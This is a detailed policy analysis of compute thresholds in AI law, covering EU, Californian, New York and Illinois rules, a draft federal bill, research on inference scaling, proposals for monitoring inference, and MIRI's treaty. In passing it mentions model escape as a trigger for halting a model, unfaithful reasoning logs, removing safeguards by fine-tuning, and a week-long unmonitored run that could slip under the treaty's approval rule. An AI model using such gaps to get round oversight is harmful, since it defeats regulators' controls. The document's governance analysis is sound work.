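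In California, developers that cross the line mostly have to disclose information. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute, so some duties apply before a model exists. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models. They face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law lets developers set the standards in these documents, as the California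 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. A misplaced line therefore matters less in California than in Europe, where a provider that crosses it must test its model and mitigate the risks.

Illinois goes further. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the Senate passed, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and all frontier developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the act itself uses the same definition of a frontier model, which includes reinforcement learning.

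New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from these if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. Lawmakers amended the act in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law follows California on which models it covers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a revenue test now decides which developers count as large. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

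California's definition has no distillation clause, so New York's clause is apparently gone. Without such a clause, a developer could train a model with 3×10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house, use 10^25 FLOP to distil it into a smaller model, and release only the smaller one. The large model would still make the company a frontier developer, but on a plain reading the small model would not need a transparency report. A rival that distilled the large model by collecting its answers might have no duties at all.

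The state definitions also omit synthetic data generation. Generating text before the original training run is hard to describe as a modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This gap could become large, since AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will devote 20% of its compute to generating such data. Adding synthetic data generation to the list, using the European recital's wording, would close most of the gap.

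Fine-tuning also raises the question of whether a company that modifies another's model must count the compute used to train the original. If it must, Lawfare notes, Airbnb might technically qualify as a frontier developer because it uses the Chinese model Qwen, although it does nothing to advance AI. If it need not, companies such as Cursor could fine-tune open models into products near the frontier and escape the law. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer favours excluding the original developer's compute, because it refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Lawfare proposes counting compute cumulatively but restricting which companies can be frontier developers.

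The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would have addressed part of this problem. It freed the original developer from responsibility for versions made by unaffiliated people, and made those people responsible if they met the definition themselves. The engrossed bill does not contain the passage.

| Law | Line | Computation counted | Route to a new number |
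|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable | All work to improve the model before deployment, including synthetic data | Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Legislature, which last amended the definition in March 2026 |
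| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Legislature, with a yearly report from 2029 |

### Who can move the lines, and in which direction

The European Commission has the fastest route to changing its threshold. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act whenever this is necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act changes specified parts of a law without a new round of legislation. The article lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as developments that could make an amendment necessary. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

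Those two developments can justify opposite changes to the threshold. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for some dangerous capability, a threshold meant to catch that capability should also be halved. Better hardware lets more developers train with 10^25 FLOP, and many of their models may pose little risk, which Heim and Koessler count as a reason to raise the threshold. "The state of the art" doesn't resolve the conflict, because it could mean the size of the latest runs or what a run of a given size can now achieve.

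California's review is slower and has a clearer direction. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. For the first review, its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on all three, due before 1 June 2026. The state's tracking page for the report, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing as of August. The department can only advise. According to the committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power.

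The department must keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As runs grow, this favors raising the threshold, even if models trained with 10^26 FLOP become more dangerous in the meantime. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may need additional legislation. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on all three criteria, while capability tests are slow, complicated and impossible to run on a model that does not yet exist. So even if returns to pretraining collapse, the department is likely to keep a definition based mainly on compute, perhaps counting more kinds of it.

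The engrossed Illinois bill requires a yearly report, starting in 2029, with "recommended updates to this Act, if any". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act that would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations submit them to the Department of Energy for testing. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

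The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment submitted while California was designing its approach, warned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, partly because of algorithmic efficiency and distillation. If better algorithms do replace compute as the main source of capability gains, the European Commission can lower its threshold or designate individual models. American states cannot designate models, so a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP is outside SB 53 however badly it does in safety tests. Lowering the threshold would take separate legislation in each state.

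### What a first filter has to do

How much a misplaced line matters depends on its purpose. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to show regulators which models might be risky and to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. It can do both even if compute ranks models' risks badly, so long as the dangerous models are above the line. They accept that capability tests, risk estimates and effective compute would track danger better, but these are harder to measure. Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger precautionary safeguards only if the developer could remove them once they proved unnecessary.

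The argument for a compute threshold depends on there being some minimum amount of compute below which dangerous capabilities are unlikely, not on a smooth scaling curve. Better algorithms and distillation both lower that minimum. Heim and Koessler allow for this and recommend combining compute with other metrics as scaling laws cease to hold. For example, capability evaluations could catch the most capable models, and user numbers could catch the most widely used.

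A filter also becomes expensive when it catches too much. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will have crossed each line by the end of 2028. They expect 165 above 10^25, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26, with an interval from 45 to 148. When they wrote, in April 2025, Epoch AI's data showed about 30 above the lower line and two above the higher one. Their forecast for 10^26 is compatible with Epoch's own projection of tens to hundreds of models by 2030. (An American export rule of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Framework, also used 10^26, to define "controlled models"; the Trump administration has since dropped it.)

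Their forecast starts with the total compute used for AI, which they project to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold, which gets three times the weight, and the historical rate of 6.3-fold. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern that held from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute in total. They also assume that the largest run uses at least 5% of the year's training compute, and let its share vary widely above that.

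Kumar and Manning list reasons why these counts differ from the number of regulated models. The EU will not regulate a model available only in China, and its rules may not reach image generators. The number could also be higher, because companies that modify existing models may come under the rules and the underlying data set misses many smaller models. The forecast also relies on data from years when developers normally built better models by enlarging pretraining runs. If the returns to larger runs fade and developers stop enlarging them, fewer models will cross the thresholds than forecast. If developers move the compute into reinforcement learning instead, the laws in force will still count it, so the forecast may hold up reasonably well even though its method did not model that shift.

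### A line relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also model a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The number of new models above the fixed lines, by contrast, grows each year.

The number of regulated models stays stable because of how the model divides up compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of all training compute. Suppose the largest run takes 20% of a year's total and the models in this group average 30% of its size. The group then contains roughly 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3) = 15 models, whatever the year's total. If the largest run took half of the total, the group would contain six. The number of regulated models thus depends on how concentrated the industry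 is and hardly at all on how fast compute grows, which is attractive for a regulator with a fixed staff.

The relative line is a poor way to track danger, though. If Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview with 10^27 FLOP, as Ryan Greenblatt guessed, the line would now be 10^26, the same as the states' number. Suppose another company then used a whole gigawatt site for one 90-day run and reached 3.4×10^27 FLOP. The line would rise to 3.4×10^26, and models between the old line and the new one would no longer be covered, although they hadn't changed. This would happen even if the new model was a disappointment, as many people thought GPT-4.5 was.

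The case for a relative line therefore depends heavily on returns to pretraining. While those returns hold, the largest runs probably produce the most capable models, so a regulator can find the frontier by size. Once they fade, size is no longer a reliable guide to capability. The line would also be hard to calculate, because developers rarely publish their compute. A government would need confidential reports from all of them, and would then have to tell the smaller ones where the line was without revealing too much about the largest.

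### The dispute over Anthropic's federal bill

The most recent dispute over a threshold concerns the AEGIS Act, a draft federal bill that Anthropic has been showing to members of Congress. Politico reported on it on 16 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story, reports that developers would have to test frontier models and have them assessed periodically by independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

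David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to the bill's threshold, which he says is 10^25 FLOP, about 100 times below the leading models. The draft is private, and neither the Reuters account nor Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives a compute figure for it. But Sacks is probably right about the 10^25 figure, because Quartz (2026) reports that the policy framework Anthropic published in June used it, and Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in that framework.

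The factor of 100 is less certain. It implies that leading models were trained with 10^27 FLOP, which matches Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview. The indirect estimate for the base model of GPT-5.6, between 1×10^26 and 3.7×10^26 FLOP, would make the factor 10 to 37. When EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 line in December 2023, the largest model in Kumar and Manning's data was Google's Gemini Ultra at 5×10^25 FLOP, only five times the line.

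In its statement to Reuters, Anthropic did not defend the 10^25 line. Its spokesperson said that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", but leading models may exceed that line by two orders of magnitude, so the description is odd. The framework's other conditions narrow its reach. According to Baker Botts, the rules would cover only developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, so a small start-up that trained a model with 2×10^25 FLOP would be exempt. The lower line would mainly bring in the second-tier models of large companies, such as MAI-Base-2. On Kumar and Manning's medians, about twice as many models exceed 10^25 FLOP as exceed 10^26, before the size test excludes any.

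Sacks's argument depends, perhaps unintentionally, on the returns to pretraining. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute is clearly less dangerous only if more compute still improves capability and both models are trained the same way. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the smaller model would have about 26% more loss above the floor. How much less dangerous that would make it is unknown, and strong post-training could make up for part of the difference. If returns to pretraining have faded, a line 100 times below the leaders could be about right, because models trained with far less compute would be nearly as capable as the leading ones. His objection is strongest if pretraining keeps improving models and the leaders keep pulling further ahead.

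Anthropic's line assumes instead that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP by current methods can do enough harm to deserve a test. Better algorithms make this more likely every year. Meta claims a more than tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency over Llama 4 Maverick, and two gains of that size would let a 10^25 run match what once took 10^27. So Anthropic can defend a low line whether larger runs bring large gains or none. Either way, the low line covers more models, but the bill's high bar for halting a model limits the added burden to testing and paperwork.

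The dispute over thresholds reflects a disagreement about whether the law should regulate the most advanced models or those that can do a particular kind of harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the federal draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. The draft would override some state laws on frontier AI, and its threshold could also affect California's. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the state law's purposes. A federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then push the department toward a lower number, while its mandate to follow the frontier would push it toward a higher one.

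Evaluators could settle part of the dispute without relying on scaling curves. They could run the biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests that the bill would require for larger models on several models that developers trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2026, using current post-training. If none came close to a dangerous result, Congress could set the initial threshold at 10^26 FLOP and have the tests repeated a year later.

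## Whether post-training and inference make a training FLOP count misleading

The results of such tests would depend on how long the evaluators let each model reason before it answers. Most current models do better when they write more tokens of reasoning, without any change in their training compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the effect on AI policy depends on whether developers use the extra inference to answer users or to train their next model.

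### Ord's argument and his revision of it

Suppose that pretraining stalls and developers put most of their additional computation into longer reasoning for users. Earlier research had found that ten times as much inference improved performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

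By this rule, giving a model trained with 10^24 FLOP 10,000 times its normal inference compute improves its performance as much as increasing its training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude. It then performs about as well as a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, though its training compute is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

Few companies could afford to use 10,000 times the usual inference on every question, but someone who wants only a few dangerous answers might. Ord approximates the compute a system uses over its lifetime as N·D + post-training + d·N·I, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers and I the number of tokens per answer. For a model at about GPT-4's level, he uses N = 10^12, D = 10^13 and I = 1,000, so answering users takes more compute than pretraining only after 10 billion answers. Using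 10,000 times as many tokens on one question would take 10 million tokens, a millionth of the number used in pretraining.

Ord saw plateaus as the main obstacle, because known methods stop gaining from more inference beyond some point. He expected developers to push that point back quickly, and noted that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. This is weak evidence, because it compares two different models and does not show that either could make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

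Ord thought training thresholds would break down under this scenario. Adding deployment compute to the total would not easily fix them, because the law would then have to regulate each use of a model instead of the model itself. Open-weight models would matter less and stolen weights would lose value, because anyone using them would have to pay for the inference. Governments would also find it harder to follow frontier development by watching the largest data centres, because developers can spread inference over many sites much more easily than training.

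Developers could instead use long reasoning to produce training data. A model writes many proofs or programs, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the developer pretrains the next model on the rest. Ord thought this alone would mostly revive the old pattern of growing pretraining runs, in which case thresholds and large data centres would remain important.

He worried more about repeating the cycle, in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new version to give the same answers directly, lets that version reason at length, and so on. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, its estimated rating was 5,185 when it searched ahead and 3,055 when it didn't, the latter roughly that of a human professional. If the method worked as well for language models, a developer could improve a model greatly without making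 it larger.

The inference in such a cycle counts as training compute under the EU's AI Act, so the model could well cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market, and a company could go through several rounds in private first. California's law covers part of this gap, since large developers must send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

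Ord's revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published that October, is more cautious than his February version, saying that inference would "complicate" rather than "derail" governance by compute thresholds. He now says that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. He also qualifies his earlier claim about stolen and open weights. They become less useful to anyone who wants to run a model at scale, but someone who needs only a few good answers, for example about biological weapons, has more models to choose from. He adds that no developer has visibly made the AlphaGo Zero method work for language models, which should lower expectations of it.

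Ord suggests keeping a 10^26 FLOP threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference. He concedes that this would blur a clear rule. Developers now give nearly every large new language model that kind of post-training, so the rule would amount to little more than a single 10^24 threshold. He also suggests testing what models can do with a large inference budget and regulating them by the results. He notes that the EU's AI Act allows this but California's SB 53 does not.

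### What the training total gets wrong

Ord mostly discusses computation that a training count was never meant to include. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter pointed out in 2025 that the training total was itself becoming a poorer guide, for three reasons.

A FLOP in reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than a FLOP in pretraining. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, in its high-effort setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would lower the remaining loss by only about 0.5%, given the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier.

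The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o or said how much compute it added, as Epoch acknowledges. The scores also combine the effects of the training and of o1's longer reasoning on each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because we can compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%, with reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

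If reinforcement learning with 10% of pretraining's compute improved a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, as Epoch's other estimates suggest, each FLOP of it had the effect of about 90 FLOP of pretraining. An unweighted total would then greatly understate the model's effective training compute. Epoch warns that the problem could grow as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute. But that would require returns per FLOP to stay high, and they fall as developers use more compute for post-training. Once an extra FLOP brings the same gain in either stage, a plain sum is a reasonable measure again. The sum was probably least accurate for models like o1, which OpenAI trained when developers had barely begun to use the method. It will become misleading again whenever somebody finds another method that brings large gains for little compute.

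Epoch also objects that the totals leave out a lot of the compute developers use. In distillation, this includes the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model and to generate the outputs that the smaller "student" learns from. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Developers also train separate reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers credited such models with part of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU recital's broad wording arguably covers training reward models, which the American state laws do not mention.

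Synthetic data could become the largest omission. Epoch estimates that generating the synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of that model's pretraining compute. Epoch calls this an extreme case, but the share could go much higher. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it. If a model of the same size generates the data and the developer keeps all of it, generation adds a third to the training compute. If the developer keeps one attempt in a hundred, generation takes 33 times as much compute as training. A model just below 10^26 FLOP under California's definition could then have used more than 3×10^27 FLOP in total.

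Epoch's published estimates include compute for pretraining and post-training but not for generating synthetic data, so counts of models above 10^25 FLOP that rely on them don't quite follow the European definition.

Epoch's last objection is that tools can improve a model without any further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a much better programmer by giving it access to files, commands and outside services. No training count can reflect this improvement, however carefully a regulator defines it. Caputo (2025) raised a related legal problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The EU's threshold applies to general-purpose "models", while systems and agents built on models may become the greater source of risk.

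Like Heim and Koessler's work, the paper recommends keeping compute as a way to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny. It also recommends research into better metrics, combining compute with benchmarks and expert testing, and regulating some applications or whole organisations. It offers no weighted formula to replace the sum, because nobody knows how the different kinds of compute interact. It adds that periodically updating the thresholds would not be enough, because updates could keep up with better pretraining algorithms alone but not with a training process that keeps gaining new stages.

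### A test with public benchmark data

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026), Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tried to determine empirically how far inference can replace training. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty with compute limits far below today's legal thresholds.

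He collected the scores and output token counts of public test runs from Artificial Analysis. The runs covered four benchmarks, which were GPQA Diamond, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. He matched the models with Epoch's estimates of their training compute, sorted the runs into eight bands by token use, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for the models in each half-order-of-magnitude range of training compute between 10^22 and 10^27 FLOP.

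Ruiloba Portilla found that, among models from every half-year period he examined, scores rose with token use by less and less until they stopped rising. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks could use more tokens before they stopped improving. At any given token budget, models with more training compute scored higher. He concludes that the best performance still requires both training and inference compute, so Ord's first concern does not defeat thresholds.

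That is a fair reading, with one large qualification. Each point on his curves is an average over different models, and the models with the most training compute also tend to be newer and to have better data and algorithms, which may explain some of the advantage he attributes to training compute. The plateau is also uncertain, since the models that generate the most tokens are not the same ones that generate a moderate number.

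Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of how much inference compute is needed to offset a reduction in training compute contains an error. To score 0.70 on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude more. A difference of 1.4 orders would require 2.8 million tokens, so rounding can't explain the discrepancy. By his token counts, models trained with one order of magnitude less compute need about 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference.

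Both figures are within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch estimated in 2023, so his claim to agree with them still holds. But the correction makes inference a better substitute for training than he reports. At a rate of 1.4, if a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could make full use of 100 times as many tokens, it would match one trained with about 2.7×10^25 FLOP. At the corrected rate, it would match one trained with about 5.3×10^25 FLOP.

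Counting tokens also overstates the extra inference compute the substitution needs, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. Ord notes that under the standard recipe, ten times the training compute means about three times the parameters. The smaller model's 14 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as many FLOP, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla lists the use of tokens as a limitation, along with the wide error bars on training compute for closed models. The 14-fold figure also comes from one score on one benchmark, and the corresponding difference on the long-document test was about one order of magnitude.

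Ruiloba Portilla's best-controlled evidence comes from two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch estimates that the larger took about nine times as much training compute, 4.9×10^24 FLOP against 5.5×10^23. He compared each model's scores at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark, but the gain from extra tokens varied widely. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one for each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more.

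Overall, the larger model had its biggest advantage on the harder benchmarks, where the smaller model got less out of extra reasoning. These results point against Ruiloba Portilla's claim, in his policy discussion, that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and a good scoring model can pick out the best answer, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. If the most dangerous tasks are also among the hardest, a training threshold is more useful than Ord's example of a 10^24 FLOP model suggests.

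Other evidence makes the plateau look less certain. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in cyber tests that every doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Each extra token therefore helped less, but the gains had no obvious ceiling short of complete success. Ruiloba Portilla mostly used exam questions, where more reasoning may eventually stop helping, whereas AISI's agents could keep trying new approaches. AISI cautions that its samples were small and its curves could shift. Ruiloba Portilla also did not test repeated sampling, in which a system makes many attempts and keeps the one that works. Repeated sampling could matter most in hacking, where an attacker can check whether an exploit succeeds.

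### The more worrying result on synthetic data

Ruiloba Portilla was less reassured about Ord's other scenario, in which a model writes training data for a better model of similar size. He compared models with the sizes recommended by the Chinchilla scaling study, which found the balance of parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Relative to that optimum, models have halved in size about every 15 months, while developers have trained them on more tokens. A small model trained on a lot of text takes little compute to run, which developers need in order to generate large amounts of synthetic data.

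He also found that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had fallen about 73-fold a year at the median. The estimate is unstable, since a weighted average gave 32,000-fold, mainly because o1 was so expensive, and 27-fold after he excluded the score level that o1 distorted. Even at 27-fold a year, long reasoning traces would become cheap to produce within a year or two.

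From this he concludes that the conditions for Ord's cycle are in place, although he can't observe whether any developer is running it. Developers would want small, cheap models to serve their customers anyway, so the trend in size is weak evidence about their training methods. The falling cost is better evidence because, whatever its cause, it removes a practical obstacle. His data can't show whether a model trained through the cycle keeps improving round after round or soon stops.

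### Proposals to regulate inference

Three papers from 2026 discuss how to govern models once developers or their customers run them. *The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposed three additions to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one request and run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. For high-risk uses, they would also keep logs of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request.

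His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. It matched the scores OpenAI reported for o1. But o1 also reasons at length, so the match is better evidence that DeepSeek trained efficiently than that inference made up for less training.

Ord's strongest proposal is to test models at a high budget. In trials covering cyber security, software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare, AISI found that fixed-budget tests could systematically underestimate what AI agents can do. The underestimate was greater for newer models, and the longest and hardest tasks were cut off first. According to Ord, the EU's code already requires developers to account for inference compute, so this reform would mainly make an existing duty more precise.

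A declared limit per request would do less. An agent can make hundreds of requests for one task, as Caparelli Piochi points out, and a user can send as many as they can pay for. A limit on a customer's total use per task would be more informative, but much harder to define. He also suggests that an agent's total inference can far exceed the model's training budget. This is true of all the agents running on a model combined, but not of a single ordinary task. Three hundred requests of 100,000 tokens each total 30 million tokens, compared with 10 trillion training tokens in Ord's example.

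Caparelli Piochi admits that the proposal to log reasoning has a problem, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer. He also notes that his reforms do not cover distillation, and that the developer of an open-weight model could only describe the risks in the model's documentation, because the developer cannot control how others run it.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and rates how ready each one is. Large providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them commercially. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all record each customer's token use for billing. Other mechanisms are much further off, such as a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, which Ansari thinks would take roughly five to ten years of research.

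"Ready" here means only that the technical basis exists. Ansari also rated how well each mechanism would withstand attempts to defeat it, and found none adequate against a state-level organisation running its own models. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it. He based his ratings on the practices of commercial providers, so they are of little use for assessing a person running an open-weight model on private hardware. They are also largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

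In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about monitoring by cloud companies. They are unsure that dangerous work would stand out if a provider looked for unusual spikes in inference. Ord's arithmetic supports this doubt, since 10 million tokens on a single question is probably less than many companies use in a day. Goemans and colleagues think monitoring would be more promising if providers combined signals such as a spike in use, an automated warning about the content, and a check of the customer's identity. They consider its legal and commercial feasibility unproven.

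They would prefer that developers test what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the most the model could ever do. This suits inference, where money and time set the budget. They also want developers to retest released models when outsiders discover better techniques, and want companies that build much more capable systems on top of a model to share responsibility for the risks. Google DeepMind has an interest in that last proposal, since it would move some duties from model developers to their customers. But sharing responsibility still makes sense, because a developer can't anticipate every tool that someone will later attach to its model.

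### What a regulator should do under each outcome

If more pretraining continues to improve models, the largest ones will probably also gain the most from extra reasoning on hard tasks, as the larger gpt-oss model did. A regulator can then keep a training threshold as the first filter and focus on testing the models above it at high inference budgets. Ruiloba Portilla adds that the threshold should account for what inference can add. At the corrected exchange rate, a regulator that considers 10^26 FLOP dangerous, and expects 100 times as many tokens to remain useful, would have to set the threshold at about 2×10^24. Few legislators would accept a threshold that low, so it is more practical to test a sample of the models below the existing one.

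A shift to post-training would call for a more complete compute count. The American states would need to include compute used for reward models as well as synthetic data, while the EU would mostly need to enforce its existing broad wording. Simply adding up the compute from each stage would probably be good enough, because developers would have strong reasons to balance their resources between stages. Timing would be a harder problem, because a company could train several generations of models in private. Ord's proposal that companies disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans for improving them would then be more useful than any adjustment to the FLOP count.

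If capability gains come mainly from better algorithms, a fuller compute count won't help, because a new way of organising an agent may take almost no compute to develop. The retesting that Goemans and colleagues recommend would give the European Commission evidence to designate a model below the compute threshold. American states cannot designate models, so small models that perform far better than their training compute suggests would be the most likely to fall outside state laws.

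If all returns fall, the thresholds can stay the same, and regulators should watch inference prices. If prices fall 73-fold a year, a result that takes $10,000 of inference today would cost about $140 a year later. If they fall 27-fold, it would cost about $370. A dangerous capability that only a well-funded group could afford would come within reach of individuals even though no model had become more capable. Regulators should therefore test existing models at budgets well above what an ordinary attacker can pay now, and repeat the tests only when prices or techniques change substantially.

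## The MIRI treaty proposal and limits that must fall as algorithms improve

European and American lawmakers use compute thresholds to decide which developers must test their models and report on them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team instead proposes a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. At the planning rate used earlier, a gigawatt cluster would reach that limit in 38 minutes.

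The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its premise, repeated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues add that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they think even that figure justifies a halt. Readers who put the risk much lower will think the proposal gives up far too much, but it is one of the most detailed attempts to work out how a compute limit should change as algorithms improve.

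### The limits on training and chips

For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train without oversight.

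A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think it could stop large modifications. The limit is strict by current standards. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 1.1×10^25 FLOP, roughly 100 times the limit, if Reflection's chips ran as efficiently as they did during pretraining. The limit may still be too loose, because early reinforcement learning improves a model so much. Epoch thinks that o1's extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and the same share of a 10^24 FLOP base model's compute would be less than 10^23 FLOP.

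Governments would also have 120 days to bring every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Somebody with 16 unmonitored H100s could therefore evade the approval rule with a run of about a week but would struggle to reach the banned level.

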